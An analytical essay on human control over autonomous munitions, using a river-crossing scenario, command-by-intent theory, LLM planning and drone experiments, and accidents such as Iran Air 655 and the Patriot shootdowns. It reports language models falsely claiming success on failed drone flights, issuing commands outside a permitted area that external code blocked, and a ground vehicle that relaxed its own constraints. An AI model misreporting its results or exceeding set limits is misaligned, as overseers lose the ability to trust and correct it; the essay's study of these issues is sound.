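Some upward revision is reasonable, because software has become far better at following written and spoken orders since 2020, but the evidence for these particular upgrades is thin. Hepworth and colleagues base them on their review of the literature, recent advances in AI and the story of the ground vehicle, whose successful outcome they chose themselves. They also concede that researchers who study shared understanding measure only the human side, and that nobody has defined, formalised or measured the machine's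 understanding. That concession is hard to reconcile with a plain "yes" for shared understanding.

The command model also creates a dilemma about the commander's purpose, which is meant to guide subordinates when their orders no longer fit the situation. If the munitions only apply the limits the officer has entered, the stated purpose has no effect, and the officer has in effect given detailed orders. If the munitions use the purpose to choose between actions, the officer needs evidence that they will use it well in situations nobody foresaw.

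Hepworth and colleagues reply that a machine needs only a functional model of the mission, its constraints and its goal. This is fair, and one could test for such a model without deciding whether software "really" understands anything. The brigade could give the munitions the same limits but a different purpose in each of two trials, first to hold the near bank until reinforcements arrive and then to destroy as much armour as possible. When the tanks turn back, the munitions should stop attacking in the first case and continue in the second. If they behave the same way in both, stating the purpose has had no effect.

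Mutual trust, the only principle that machines fail to meet in both assessments, may matter less than it seems. It partly serves to make subordinates willing to take risks, because they expect their commander to support them afterwards, and a munition doesn't need that encouragement. The commander still needs a reason to leave the munition alone. Hepworth and colleagues suggest that confidence in its tested behaviour can replace trust, provided that the machine stays reliable and human oversight continues. In their own story, however, oversight lapses just when the vehicle exceeds its limit. Tests also cover only the conditions that testers anticipated, and commanders rely on a lieutenant's judgement most when something unforeseen happens. Confidence from testing is a good reason to let a weapon work alone in circumstances like those of the tests, but the reason weakens as circumstances diverge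 from them.

Soldiers may also trust a machine for bad reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that stays close to the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its software weights familiar data. The platoon could easily mistake this for loyalty and start to treat the vehicle like a military working dog.

### Orders written in advance

Devitt (2023) introduced the term in *Meaningful human command* and required much less of the machine. Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which a patient tells doctors what treatment to give or withhold once the patient can no longer decide. A commander would similarly sign an "advance control directive" for a system that will be out of contact, or that acts too quickly or too slowly for a person to follow in real time.

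Before signing the directive, the commander would work through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so that a person could judge each decision. The directive would then describe the system and its weak points, the terrain and weather that suit it, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and each person's responsibilities. It would also specify what the system must record for later review. Commanders would have to consider inaction too. Devitt asks, for example, whether an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded boat should help even if doing so would reveal the vessel's position.

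A patient's directive is not valid if it was based on misleading or insufficient information. Devitt argues that a commander who received only selected facts about a weapon likewise cannot take moral responsibility for it. The commander's signature would therefore do little to establish moral responsibility if the manufacturer or the staff had withheld news of failed trials.

Medicine is also a discouraging precedent, as Devitt admits. Much evidence shows that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life and few people can foresee the choices involved. Devitt answers that people can limit what a machine does, and that the machine, unlike a person, will not change its mind or depart from authorised actions. This reply is more convincing for one of Devitt's less controversial examples, a torpedo with one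 ship to disable, than for a crossing full of mixed traffic.

A directive with a branch for every foreseeable situation is in some tension with mission command. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster, to show that commanders need to be flexible. Such a directive looks more like that plan than like an order that states a purpose. However, a munition that runs out of instructions can break off its attack, which infantry under fire could hardly do.

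### Control before the trigger

Devitt's directive moves the important human decision to well before the strike. Lewis, of the American research organisation CNA, had used battlefield evidence in 2018 to argue that the UN talks paid too much attention to the moment of firing. About half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a helicopter crew attacked a convoy carrying women and children, believing it was preventing an attack. Humans decided to fire in both cases, so requiring a human to make that decision would not have prevented the mistakes.

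From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan did more preparation before troops had to decide whether to fire. For example, planners studied normal civilian activity in an area so that troops had fewer judgements to make under pressure. Lewis reports that these efforts reduced civilian casualties without apparent harm to the missions. People still decided whether to fire, so the Afghan experience is good evidence that preparation helps them make that decision, but it does not show that preparation can replace them.

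Wood goes further and argues that control before launch can be enough. Wood adopts a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. In Wood's view, people have meaningful control of a weapon if they understand it well enough to predict its behaviour and set its area, duration and targets accordingly, even if they cannot contact it after launch. Wood also rejects some philosophers' requirement that the system itself respond to human moral reasons, because people control thermostats, which do not respond to such reasons.

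Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration, and can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A responsible user will keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night when the drivers have gone home. Wood holds that if the user takes such precautions, knowing that some risk remains, and the weapon hits a bulldozer, it was still under meaningful human control, just as a soldier who throws a grenade into an occupied building controls the grenade. On this account, control establishes who is responsible for a strike, but a reviewer needs separate evidence that the strike was acceptable or that the weapon is safe.

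Britain took a similar position in the 2026 talks, warning that focusing narrowly on one point in a weapon's life cycle would miss controls at other points that support lawful conduct. But if designers, testers, planners and officers share control, each may assume that someone else has accounted for the ambulances. Unless a named person is responsible for each decision, life-cycle control can end up weaker than a rule that covers only the decision to fire.

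In practice, these accounts differ less than their names suggest. Devitt, Wood and the ICRC all accept decisions made before launch, and the commander in the ground vehicle story also sets limits before it leaves. The accounts differ over what the machine should do when something happens that nobody planned for. Under Devitt's directive, it may do only what the commander has authorised, whereas under command by intent it should improvise to achieve the commander's purpose.

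### The river crossing when the link fails

Suppose jamming cuts the link for 40 minutes, and five tanks approach the crossing with two armoured ambulances behind them. The brigade has already limited strikes without contact to at most two per outage, within ten minutes of losing the link, and only against tracked vehicles with gun turrets at the crossing or its approach. The officer and the munitions have different tasks under human control than under human command.

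| Approach | The officer's work before launch | What the munitions may do during the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Control over each attack | Arrange backup links and other weapons to cover the crossing | Circle, return or disarm themselves |
| Control over effects | Judge that any strike within the limits would be lawful | Strike up to two matching vehicles in the first ten minutes |
| Advance control directive | Rehearse foreseeable situations and sign instructions for each | Follow the instruction that fits, and break off if none does |
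| Command by intent | State the purpose, the limits and when to report | Choose which vehicles to strike, and when, to serve the purpose |

Control over each attack fully protects the ambulances from the munitions, but it leaves all five tanks to the brigade's other weapons. Control over effects could stop two tanks, but it depends on what the officer knew before launch, including whether any ambulance on that front has a turret and whether civilians might be close to a tank when a munition hits it.

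A directive would make the officer think about more situations. It might require the munitions to hold fire when an ambulance is within 50 metres of a tank, or when the column turns round. It would not help with a tank carrying wounded soldiers on its hull unless somebody had thought of that and the munitions' sensors could recognise it. Otherwise the munitions might attack the tank as an ordinary target, because a munition breaks off only if it can detect that its instructions no longer fit.

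Command by intent offers the most if the software is good. The munitions could ignore a light vehicle at the head of the column and save their two strikes for the tanks that matter most. But if they have used both strikes and a third tank enters the water, software that relaxed its constraints as the ground vehicle did would strike again, because the purpose is to keep armour off the near bank. A human lieutenant might exceed an order in the same way and be right. But the brigade capped the munitions' strikes in case their recognition software was making the same mistake repeatedly. If that software has misidentified the first two vehicles, its classification of the third as a tank is no reason to lift the cap.

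The brigade can avoid this problem by letting the munitions use the purpose only to hold fire, never to strike outside the limits. They could hold fire on their own when the tanks turn back or when a light vehicle isn't worth a munition. An enemy could exploit this by faking a retreat, and a munition that wrongly holds fire will let a tank across. The brigade may still be able to stop that tank with another weapon, but it cannot undo a strike on an ambulance.

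## Putting a commander's intent into a form a machine can follow

Before the munitions can use the commander's purpose, even just to hold fire, someone has to express it in a form software can act on. A lieutenant would fill in what the commander left unsaid, but software needs categories, boundaries and numbers, or a language model (software trained on text) that can turn a sentence into them.

### What each form loses

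| Form | Example at the river | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Tracked vehicle with a gun turret | Who is inside, and what they are doing |
| Permitted area | The crossing and its approach on the far bank | Armour that crosses two kilometres upstream |
| Hard constraint | Never strike a vehicle marked with a red cross | Cases the author overlooked or the sensor cannot detect |
| Objective function | Points for stopping tanks, minus a penalty for civilian deaths | The difference between harms one may trade off and harms one may not |
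| Stopping condition | Stop after six hours | The event the time limit stood for |
| Plain-language order | "Keep enemy armour off the near bank" | Certainty about how the software will read it |

Rules of engagement, a commander's orders on when troops may use force, can be difficult to turn into hard constraints. Many already have the form "fire only if", but they often depend on terms such as "hostile intent". A programmer has to replace those terms with something a sensor can measure, such as a vehicle driving towards the bank faster than 10 kilometres an hour, but a lost farmer's vehicle could meet the same condition.

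An objective function scores the possible actions so that software can pick the best. Suppose the score for a strike is

10q − wd

where q is the chance that the strike stops a tank, d is the expected number of civilian deaths and w is the penalty for each death. If q is 0.6 and d is 0.25, a penalty of 20 gives a score of 1, and the munition strikes. A penalty of 30 gives −1.5, and it holds fire. The commander's judgement about acceptable harm has become the number w, which an engineer may have chosen months earlier. The formula also goes wrong if it counts tanks destroyed rather than tanks kept off the near bank, because tanks driving away from the river then earn the same points.

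The six-hour limit is a proxy for the arrival of reinforcements. The munitions will stop too soon if the reinforcements come two hours late, and may attack them if they come an hour early with their own tanks and cross the river.

Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with expert systems, which ran on hand-written knowledge and worked only within a narrow scope. Human experts had to close the gap between what the designers intended and what happened in use (Schraagen, 2024, *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*). In one study, technicians using a fault-finding system had to follow vague instructions, guess their purpose, and get the system back on track after its errors.

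A drone that accepts only fixed commands such as "take off" and "scan area" cannot follow an order to check a collapsed, red-roofed building for survivors, an example from *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025). A language model will accept the order but may not do what the speaker meant.

### The river order in two sentences

The commander's intent at the river might read: "Keep enemy armour off the near bank for six hours so that reinforcements can take up positions there. Spare ambulances, civilians and anyone who surrenders."

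The brigade's staff turn the commander's intent into rules for the munitions. They keep the limits already set, including the profile of a tracked vehicle with a gun turret, and stop everything after six hours. They also forbid strikes on any vehicle that shows a red cross or red crescent or is within 50 metres of civilian traffic. Although the staff wrote these rules carefully, a munition can follow them exactly and still defeat the commander's purpose.

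An enemy medical unit has run out of ambulances, so it converts an infantry fighting vehicle into one. It removes the gun, leaves the turret in place and paints a red cross on each side. Mud soon covers the crosses. The munition detects tracks and a turret but no emblem, so it strikes the vehicle.

A tank halts on the approach and its crew climb onto the hull with their hands up. The translation of the commander's intent doesn't mention people, so the machine strikes the tank. The strike kills soldiers whom the commander wanted to spare and does nothing to protect the near bank, because that tank was not going to cross.

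Refugee families on foot fill the bridge, and a tank drives in among them. The 50-metre rule still allows the munition to strike, because whoever wrote it took "civilian traffic" to mean vehicles.

The staff could add rules to the translation, but each rule creates a new problem. Holding fire whenever people are on a hull would spare the crew, but infantry also ride into battle on tanks. Holding fire near people on foot would spare the refugees, but would also protect any tank with soldiers walking beside it. An enemy who learned of this rule would have a reason to drive civilians onto the bridge. No rule will make an emblem visible to a camera through mud. The staff could forbid strikes when the view of a vehicle's sides is poor, but on a smoky river bank that might be most of the time. With each rule, the staff choose which mistake they would rather make, a choice the two-sentence order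 left to the subordinate.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a system must meet two conditions to be under meaningful human control. These conditions can help describe the failures above.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

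Both conditions adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action if the process behind it would respond to strong reasons for acting differently, and if the process is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system that correctly reports that no children are near a target tracks that fact only if it would have reported children had any been there.

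They illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. They also describe a British ship-defence system in the Falklands War that, by their account, classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because allies used that type of missile, although the commanders cared about who had fired it.

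The profile at the river has the same defect. The commander's reason for a strike is that enemy armour threatens the near bank, but the munition responds to tracks and a turret. The two usually coincide, so the munitions could do very well in trials without responding to the threat itself. More trials against ordinary tanks would not reveal this. Testers need cases where the vehicle's features do not match the commander's reason, such as the converted ambulance.

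Tracking does not have to be perfect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept systems that work on probabilities, provided someone sets a reasonable threshold. They also note that engineers can improve tracking by changing the surroundings, such as by giving automated cars their own lanes. Closing the bridge to civilians would likewise improve tracking for the munitions.

Tracing can fail even when each person involved meets part of the requirement. For example, the programmers may know that the munition cannot recognise a surrender but assume that the commander will allow for it. The commander may accept responsibility for the strikes but overestimate what the munition can do. Nobody then both understands the munition and accepts responsibility for its strikes, so it is outside meaningful human control although nobody meant to misuse it.

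### Near reasons and distant reasons

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, address this with a scale that orders reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. They apply it to cars, where the driver's intention to steer right is a near reason, the plan to get home is more distant, and traffic law is more distant still. Distant reasons are usually more complex, and they affect the car through nearer ones. Drivers typically hold the near reasons, while governments hold the most distant.

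Reasons are near or distant only relative to one another, and a delay does not change their order. Someone on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle around a crater acts on a near reason, even if the vehicle responds 14 minutes later. People can also hold a distant reason without any near ones, as bus passengers do when they plan to reach a stop and leave every turn to the driver. A commander who relies on munitions that are out of contact is in much the same position as the passenger.

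At the river, the officer's intention to hit a particular vehicle is the nearest reason, the plan to hold the bank is further off, and the law protecting the wounded is furthest. A munition that strikes whatever the officer approves responds well to the nearest reason and perhaps to no other. The scale makes it easier to notice when an approval conflicts with the plan or the law, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that designers still have to make the moral choice of which should prevail.

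In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that systems should track normative reasons, both near and distant, rather than intentions and plans, because people can be wrong about what they have reason to do. A normative reason is a fact that really counts in favour of acting, while a motivating reason is what moves someone to act. Someone who carries an umbrella because they wrongly expect rain has a motivating reason but no normative one.

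The objection is convincing for mistakes of fact. If the officer approves a strike on an ambulance, believing it is a tank, a munition that tracks the officer's motives will strike it, while one that tracks the facts will hold fire, as the officer would have wanted. The objection is harder to apply to disagreements over values. If a munition held fire because its software rated the civilian harm as excessive, it would in practice be following its designers' opinion of what counts as a good reason. Veluwenkamp also sees a theoretical drawback. Tracking can help settle who is responsible only if different people can have different normative reasons, which many versions of consequentialism deny.

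Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept another objection, that the framework can count a war crime as an exercise of control. If a commander knowingly carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot comply with the law, the weapon responds to that commander's reasons, and the commander is culpable. The two conclude that control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable. On Veluwenkamp's reading, such a weapon would presumably fail the tracking condition, because a criminal aim is not a good reason.

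Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to the whole arrangement of people and devices, so a simple device can pass if the people around it supply the judgement. This weakens Wood's objection that people control thermostats even though thermostats respond to no moral reasons. A munition out of contact, however, has nobody around it, so the judgement has to be in the software or in the limits set before launch.

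### Experiments with language models

Planning software based on language models has existed for several years. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, which takes mission information as text or images and returns courses of action within seconds. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) identifies the first stage of such planning as the one that needs the most precision. In that stage, software can extract the higher commander's intent and the specified tasks from the text of an order, but someone or something must infer the remaining tasks, which commanders normally do by their own judgement.

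*MA-Bench* (2026), by Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, mostly at Scale AI, is the most detailed test of this stage. It gave 20 language models ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents, including orders, intelligence summaries and the commander's guidance. Each model had to write a mission analysis, which states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Another language model marked these analyses against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by experts. On a sample, it agreed only moderately with four qualified planners, about as well as they agreed with one another.

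The best model met 62 percent of the requirements. Under the main conditions, the pass rate across models depended heavily on how much the models had to infer.

| What the requirement called for | Share passed |
|---|---|
| A point stated in one document | 58% |
| A point assembled from several documents | 49% |
| A judgement that no document stated | 33% |

About 60 percent of the failures were omissions, and fewer than 2 percent were wrong or unsupported statements. One analysis listed a hostile regime's weaknesses and, elsewhere, recommended publishing evidence of the regime's killings. An officer reading it would find no false sentence to correct, but it never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, which was the point of the commander's approach.

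The documents were deliberately incomplete, and some of their figures conflicted. In one scenario, US forces had to protect Cuban civilians while also preparing plans for regime change that would take effect only if a later decision activated them. A good analysis had to point out the tension between these tasks and keep them separate. The models often handled uncertainty badly. When asked to list known facts, 44 percent of the time they made mistakes that the experts had flagged in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. They did worst, at 31 percent, on identifying what the commander still needed to find out. That is a serious weakness when an order is vague, because a good subordinate would ask about it.

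No human staff wrote analyses for comparison, so these scores do not show that the models plan worse than people. A 3,000-word limit caused some of the omissions. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the limit, one model's score rose by 0.12 on a scale where 1 is a perfect analysis.

Drones are an easier test in one respect, because a flight recorder shows what happened. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) connected eleven models to two standard autopilots and described each mission in one paragraph of plain English. On six routine missions in simulation, such as flying a square or returning to the launch point, eight models passed at least 90 percent of their trials with one autopilot and seven did so with the other. These rates are somewhat inflated, because the researchers repeated some failed flights, but no successful ones, after fixing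 faults in their own software.

One routine mission included an instruction to hover for about ten seconds. Only 26 of 110 trials came within two seconds of that, and when the scoring included the hover, only one model reached 90 percent with the first autopilot and three with the second. A language model has no clock and can let time pass only by calling another function. The models also reported success in 62 of 124 failed flights across the whole project. In 28 of those 62 cases, a message from the experimenters' own server had encouraged the error, often by returning the word "success" when the autopilot had accepted a command but the drone had not yet moved.

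Ramos Silva and Burke also told the models to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, outside a permitted area. The models declined in 48 of 110 trials and issued the command in the rest. A separate program that the models could not alter blocked the command every time it was issued. This is a strong reason to put the munitions' permitted area, strike cap and six-hour limit in ordinary code, whatever software interprets the order.

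Two smaller results show how much success depends on the task. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a group of drones given a single instruction to search for an incident located it in 95.7 percent of 255 simulated missions. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), the best combination of models completed 40 percent of its missions. In some of the failed flights, every command was valid and the software recognised the object correctly, but the drone stopped short of a target circle half a metre in radius or flew past it. None of these experiments varied the purpose while keeping the limits the same, so they offer little evidence on whether a stated purpose guides a machine.

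### Whether present systems can interpret intent

Annett and Giordano, of the US National Defense University, claimed that AI systems cannot yet interpret intent accurately. Most of these experiments came later, and they allow a more specific answer. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* usefully splits the problem into whether machines can understand intent, build it into a decision, maintain it throughout, and consider how an adversary perceives it.

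The models in MA-Bench passed 66 percent of the requirements for understanding the higher command's mission and intent, but did half as well on judgements not stated in any document. In building intent into decisions, they carried 72 percent of the limits into their analyses, and most of the drone models turned clear orders into successful flights. Models did worse at maintaining intent, with three of nine passing when they had to supervise long survey flights. None of these experiments tested how an adversary perceives intent or whether a system can recognise surrender.

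The claim is too sweeping for clear, routine orders, but it looks right for the unstated part of an order, at least if "accurately" means reliably enough to act on without a check. Annett and Giordano's recommendation that people evaluate and approve each engagement does not depend on the broad version of the claim. An officer can correct a flawed plan before anyone acts on it, but not a munition that misreads its order while the link is down.

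A sensible way to use language models at the river would therefore be to have one draft the profile and constraints before launch. Officers could then correct the draft, and ordinary code could enforce the result. The officers' review is the weak point, because the models mostly err by leaving things out, and people find it hard to notice omissions in a fluent document. The officers need an independent list to check the draft against.

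### From ethical worries to testable requirements

Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) compiled such a list at CNA for the US Navy in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*. They drew 4,641 separate concerns from almost 200 documents, some by campaigners against autonomous weapons and others by armed forces, and included material on self-driving cars and facial recognition. They then removed duplicates, concerns that autonomy does not cause, and concerns that nobody could measure or act on. This left 565 questions in the study's main text and 559 in its summary form, in 13 groups such as command and control, protected people and objects, and the adequacy of testing.

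Each question can become a contract requirement. For example, "Can the system recognise symbols such as a red cross?" becomes "The system shall recognise symbols such as a red cross." A programme manager discards the questions that do not apply and sorts the rest into essential "threshold" requirements and desirable "objective" ones. If a system cannot meet a threshold requirement, the manager has to find more money, relax the requirement and accept the risk, or halt the programme. Commanders then use the same questions as a checklist before an operation, much as pilots do before a flight.

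Stumborg and colleagues chose not to rank the questions, because each question's importance depends on the mission. They also did not treat frequent mention as a sign of importance. Only two of the documents raised the ability to recognise surrender, yet at the river that ability could decide whether a crew lives.

Most of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a "shall" sentence is only the start of a test. Someone still has to specify distances, conditions and pass marks. For the river, with invented figures, the result might look like this:

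| Situation | Question in the study, shortened | A requirement that testers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Converted ambulance | Can the system recognise protective symbols? | Holds fire on 99 of 100 marked vehicles at 300 metres, in smoke, with half the emblem covered |
| Surrendering crew | Can it detect surrender by troops with no training in how to signal to it? | Holds fire in 95 of 100 staged surrenders, with the crew on or beside the vehicle |
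| Refugees on the bridge | Can it account for unknown civilians near a target? | Holds fire in 99 of 100 trials with a group on foot within 50 metres of a tank |
| Lost link | Can it follow the original human intent on target selection? | Stops attacking when tanks turn back, if the stated purpose is to hold the bank |

A munition could pass the first three tests by never firing, so the contract would also need to set a minimum share of real tanks that it must strike. Other questions are harder to turn into tests. One is whether a system will respond only to instructions that follow the commander's intent, which no tester could check until someone had written down which instructions the intent rules out. Others are about whether a system that loses its link can carry on, wait, return to base or destroy itself. A weapon might be able to do all four, and the commander would still have to choose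 one.

The method also covers only what somebody thought to write down. A munition might pass the ambulance test and the refugee test separately, then fail when an ambulance is stuck in a crowd of refugees. Stumborg and colleagues acknowledge that limited budgets will leave some risks in place, and that the commanders who receive the system will inherit them. If the munitions failed the surrender test and the brigade had to take them anyway, the commander would need to know about the failure before deciding whether to let them select targets without a link.

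## Estimating accidents and unintended behaviour

A commander who must accept munitions with a known weakness needs a rough estimate of the harm that weakness could cause. Enemies can cause failures deliberately, but weapons also fail by accident because of software errors, confusing displays or untested conditions.

### Damage before correction

Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that an autonomous weapon can be more dangerous than a supervised one even if it fails less often, because it can do more damage before a person corrects it. He compares radar-attacking weapons that could all use the same seeker. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose position the crew knows or suspects. The Harpy drone can search for more than two and a half hours, so a faulty seeker has far more chances to find a wrong target, though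 each Harpy can hit only one. A larger drone that carried several missiles and chose its own targets could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles. If a person had to approve each shot, they could stop the drone after the first.

Scharre's argument can be written as a formula:

expected harm = chance of failure × engagements before correction × harm per engagement

The earlier river calculation covered separate mistakes about separate vehicles. Here a failure is a persistent fault, such as a software update that makes the munitions misidentify every armoured ambulance as a tank. Suppose the chance of such a fault during the six hours is 2 percent, each wrong strike kills three people, and enough ambulances cross to use up all 20 munitions.

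| Arrangement | Wrong strikes before correction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| An officer checks each strike before allowing the next | 1 | 0.06 |
| Nobody checks for six hours | 20 | 1.2 |
| Nobody checks, but the munitions stop after two strikes | 2 | 0.12 |

Without the checks, the fault would have to be 20 times rarer to bring expected deaths back to 0.06. The cap achieves most of that reduction without a radio link. However, the brigade's cap is two strikes per outage, so ten outages could still use up all 20 unless someone looks at what the munitions hit each time the link returns.

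The first row assumes that the officer recognises the burning vehicle as an ambulance. If the officer takes three strikes to recognise it, expected deaths rise to 0.18. Scharre accepts that people often notice a failure only after it has done some damage, and values human involvement mainly for limiting further damage.

As in the earlier calculation, the average doesn't show how the wrong strikes are spread, which differs between software and people. If 20 human crews each had an independent 2 percent chance of hitting one ambulance, they would hit 0.4 ambulances on average, the same as the unchecked munitions. But the crews would have a 33 percent chance of hitting at least one and practically no chance of hitting 20, while the munitions would probably hit none and have a 2 percent chance of hitting 20. Scharre worries about the second pattern because every copy of a program shares its flaws,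 whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all make the same mistake. A commander could reasonably prefer the crews, since destroying 20 ambulances in one afternoon might change how the enemy fights the rest of the war.

### Two theories of accidents

The chance of failure is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, and some theorists doubt that anyone can estimate it for complicated systems. In his normal accident theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and each event sets off the next too quickly for people to step in.

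Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the valve's indicator light. A second valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

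Supporters of high-reliability theory are more hopeful. They point to organisations that run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents, and attribute this to constant worry about failure, learning from near misses and deference to experienced people on the spot. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of checks on design, materials, construction and testing, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under it.

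The UN disarmament research institute's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (UNIDIR, 2016) reproduces the political scientist Scott Sagan's comparison of two theories of accidents. According to high-reliability theory, backup parts make a system safer, whereas in normal accident theory they add interactions, hide what is happening and encourage people to take risks.

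The claim that accidents are inevitable over a long enough period fits almost any safety record, including that of SUBSAFE, so it doesn't help much in choosing between two weapons. Perrow's idea of coupling is more practical, because a commander can change how tightly a system is coupled. Scharre compares a person who approves each shot to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a falling stock market. Approving each shot separates one strike from the next and gives people time to notice that something is wrong. High-reliability theory is less useful to the brigade at the river, because the munitions will be out of contact when an experienced person on the spot would be most valuable. Scharre also thinks it would be effectively impossible to hold every military unit using autonomous weapons, in every country, to the standards of American submariners.

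### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced air-defence system, but its crew identified the target and decided to fire.

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, describes the sequence of events. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian speedboats when Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. An operator picked up a military identification signal, most likely from an F-14 fighter on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. A sailor looked for the flight in the timetable but missed it, partly because the control room was dark, the flight was late and Dubai was in another time zone. The ship sent ten warnings on two distress frequencies but none on air traffic control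 frequencies, and the airliner didn't answer.

The captain then asked for an update on the contact by its track number, 4474. By then the Aegis computer had given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards an aircraft carrier. The crew replied that 4474 was descending, which was true of the jet, but the ship's own radar showed the airliner climbing. On a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, the commander saw the climb and correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian, but did not pass this on because he assumed the *Vincennes* had better information.

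Investigators could not explain the reports that the aircraft was descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in an endorsement attached to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that Aegis had "performed as designed" and collected accurate data. Crowe considered the captain's decision reasonable because the captain had less than five minutes to make it. He doubted that the altitude error had been decisive, but still wanted a display that showed whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defense secretary announced changes to the displays and ruled out disciplining the crew.

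Crowe mainly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gun battle. Cox's history makes that harder to accept, because the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters against standing orders. The first public version of the investigation omitted this fact.

Although people checked it at several points, this single wrong engagement killed 290 people. In the formula, limiting the number of engagements does little good when the harm from each is so large. A failure rate that covers only the equipment can also mislead. The sensors supplied correct data in this case, so a count of sensor faults would not have included it.

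### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. In March it misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The electronic system through which friendly aircraft identify themselves worked poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

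Commanders then told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before any launch. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence, explains how this precaution failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to leave standby fired. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, searched with its own seeker and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

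The standby rule was a backup that contributed to an accident, as normal accident theory predicts. It added a step before firing, but it also meant that an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. The Air Force then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. There were no further shootdowns, but in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of combat.

Analysts count Patriot's friendly-fire incidents differently. Scharre and Hawley give two shootdowns in 11 engagements, or 18 percent. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) counts three incidents in 12, including one in which an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft. A Pentagon advisory board noted that 60 batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, which gave Patriot millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. Measured against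 those chances, mistakes were extremely rare. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but a buyer who sees only the rate per chance could badly underestimate the danger. Scharre notes that an error rate of 1 in 10,000, which sounds safe, would produce 100 friendly-fire incidents over a million encounters.

Neither accident surprised Hawley, who had warned about relying on automatic operation in an unpublished 1992 paper. The Army later reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews. Hawley concludes that Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations in 2003 and still were not in 2017, partly because soldiers move to other jobs before they become expert.

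### Mistakes that begin in procurement

Ding argues that both theories start too late in a weapon's life. They examine how armed forces operate a system, but many of the decisions that make accidents likely come years earlier, when officials write the requirements and a contractor designs the software. The Pentagon has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which requirements, design, development, testing and use follow in sequence. Operators try the product near the end, when major changes are slow and expensive.

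In Ding's account, this causes accidents in three ways. Designers produce displays that are hard to use under stress. They overlook hazards that an operator would have spotted. When testing reveals a problem, the armed forces often field the system anyway.

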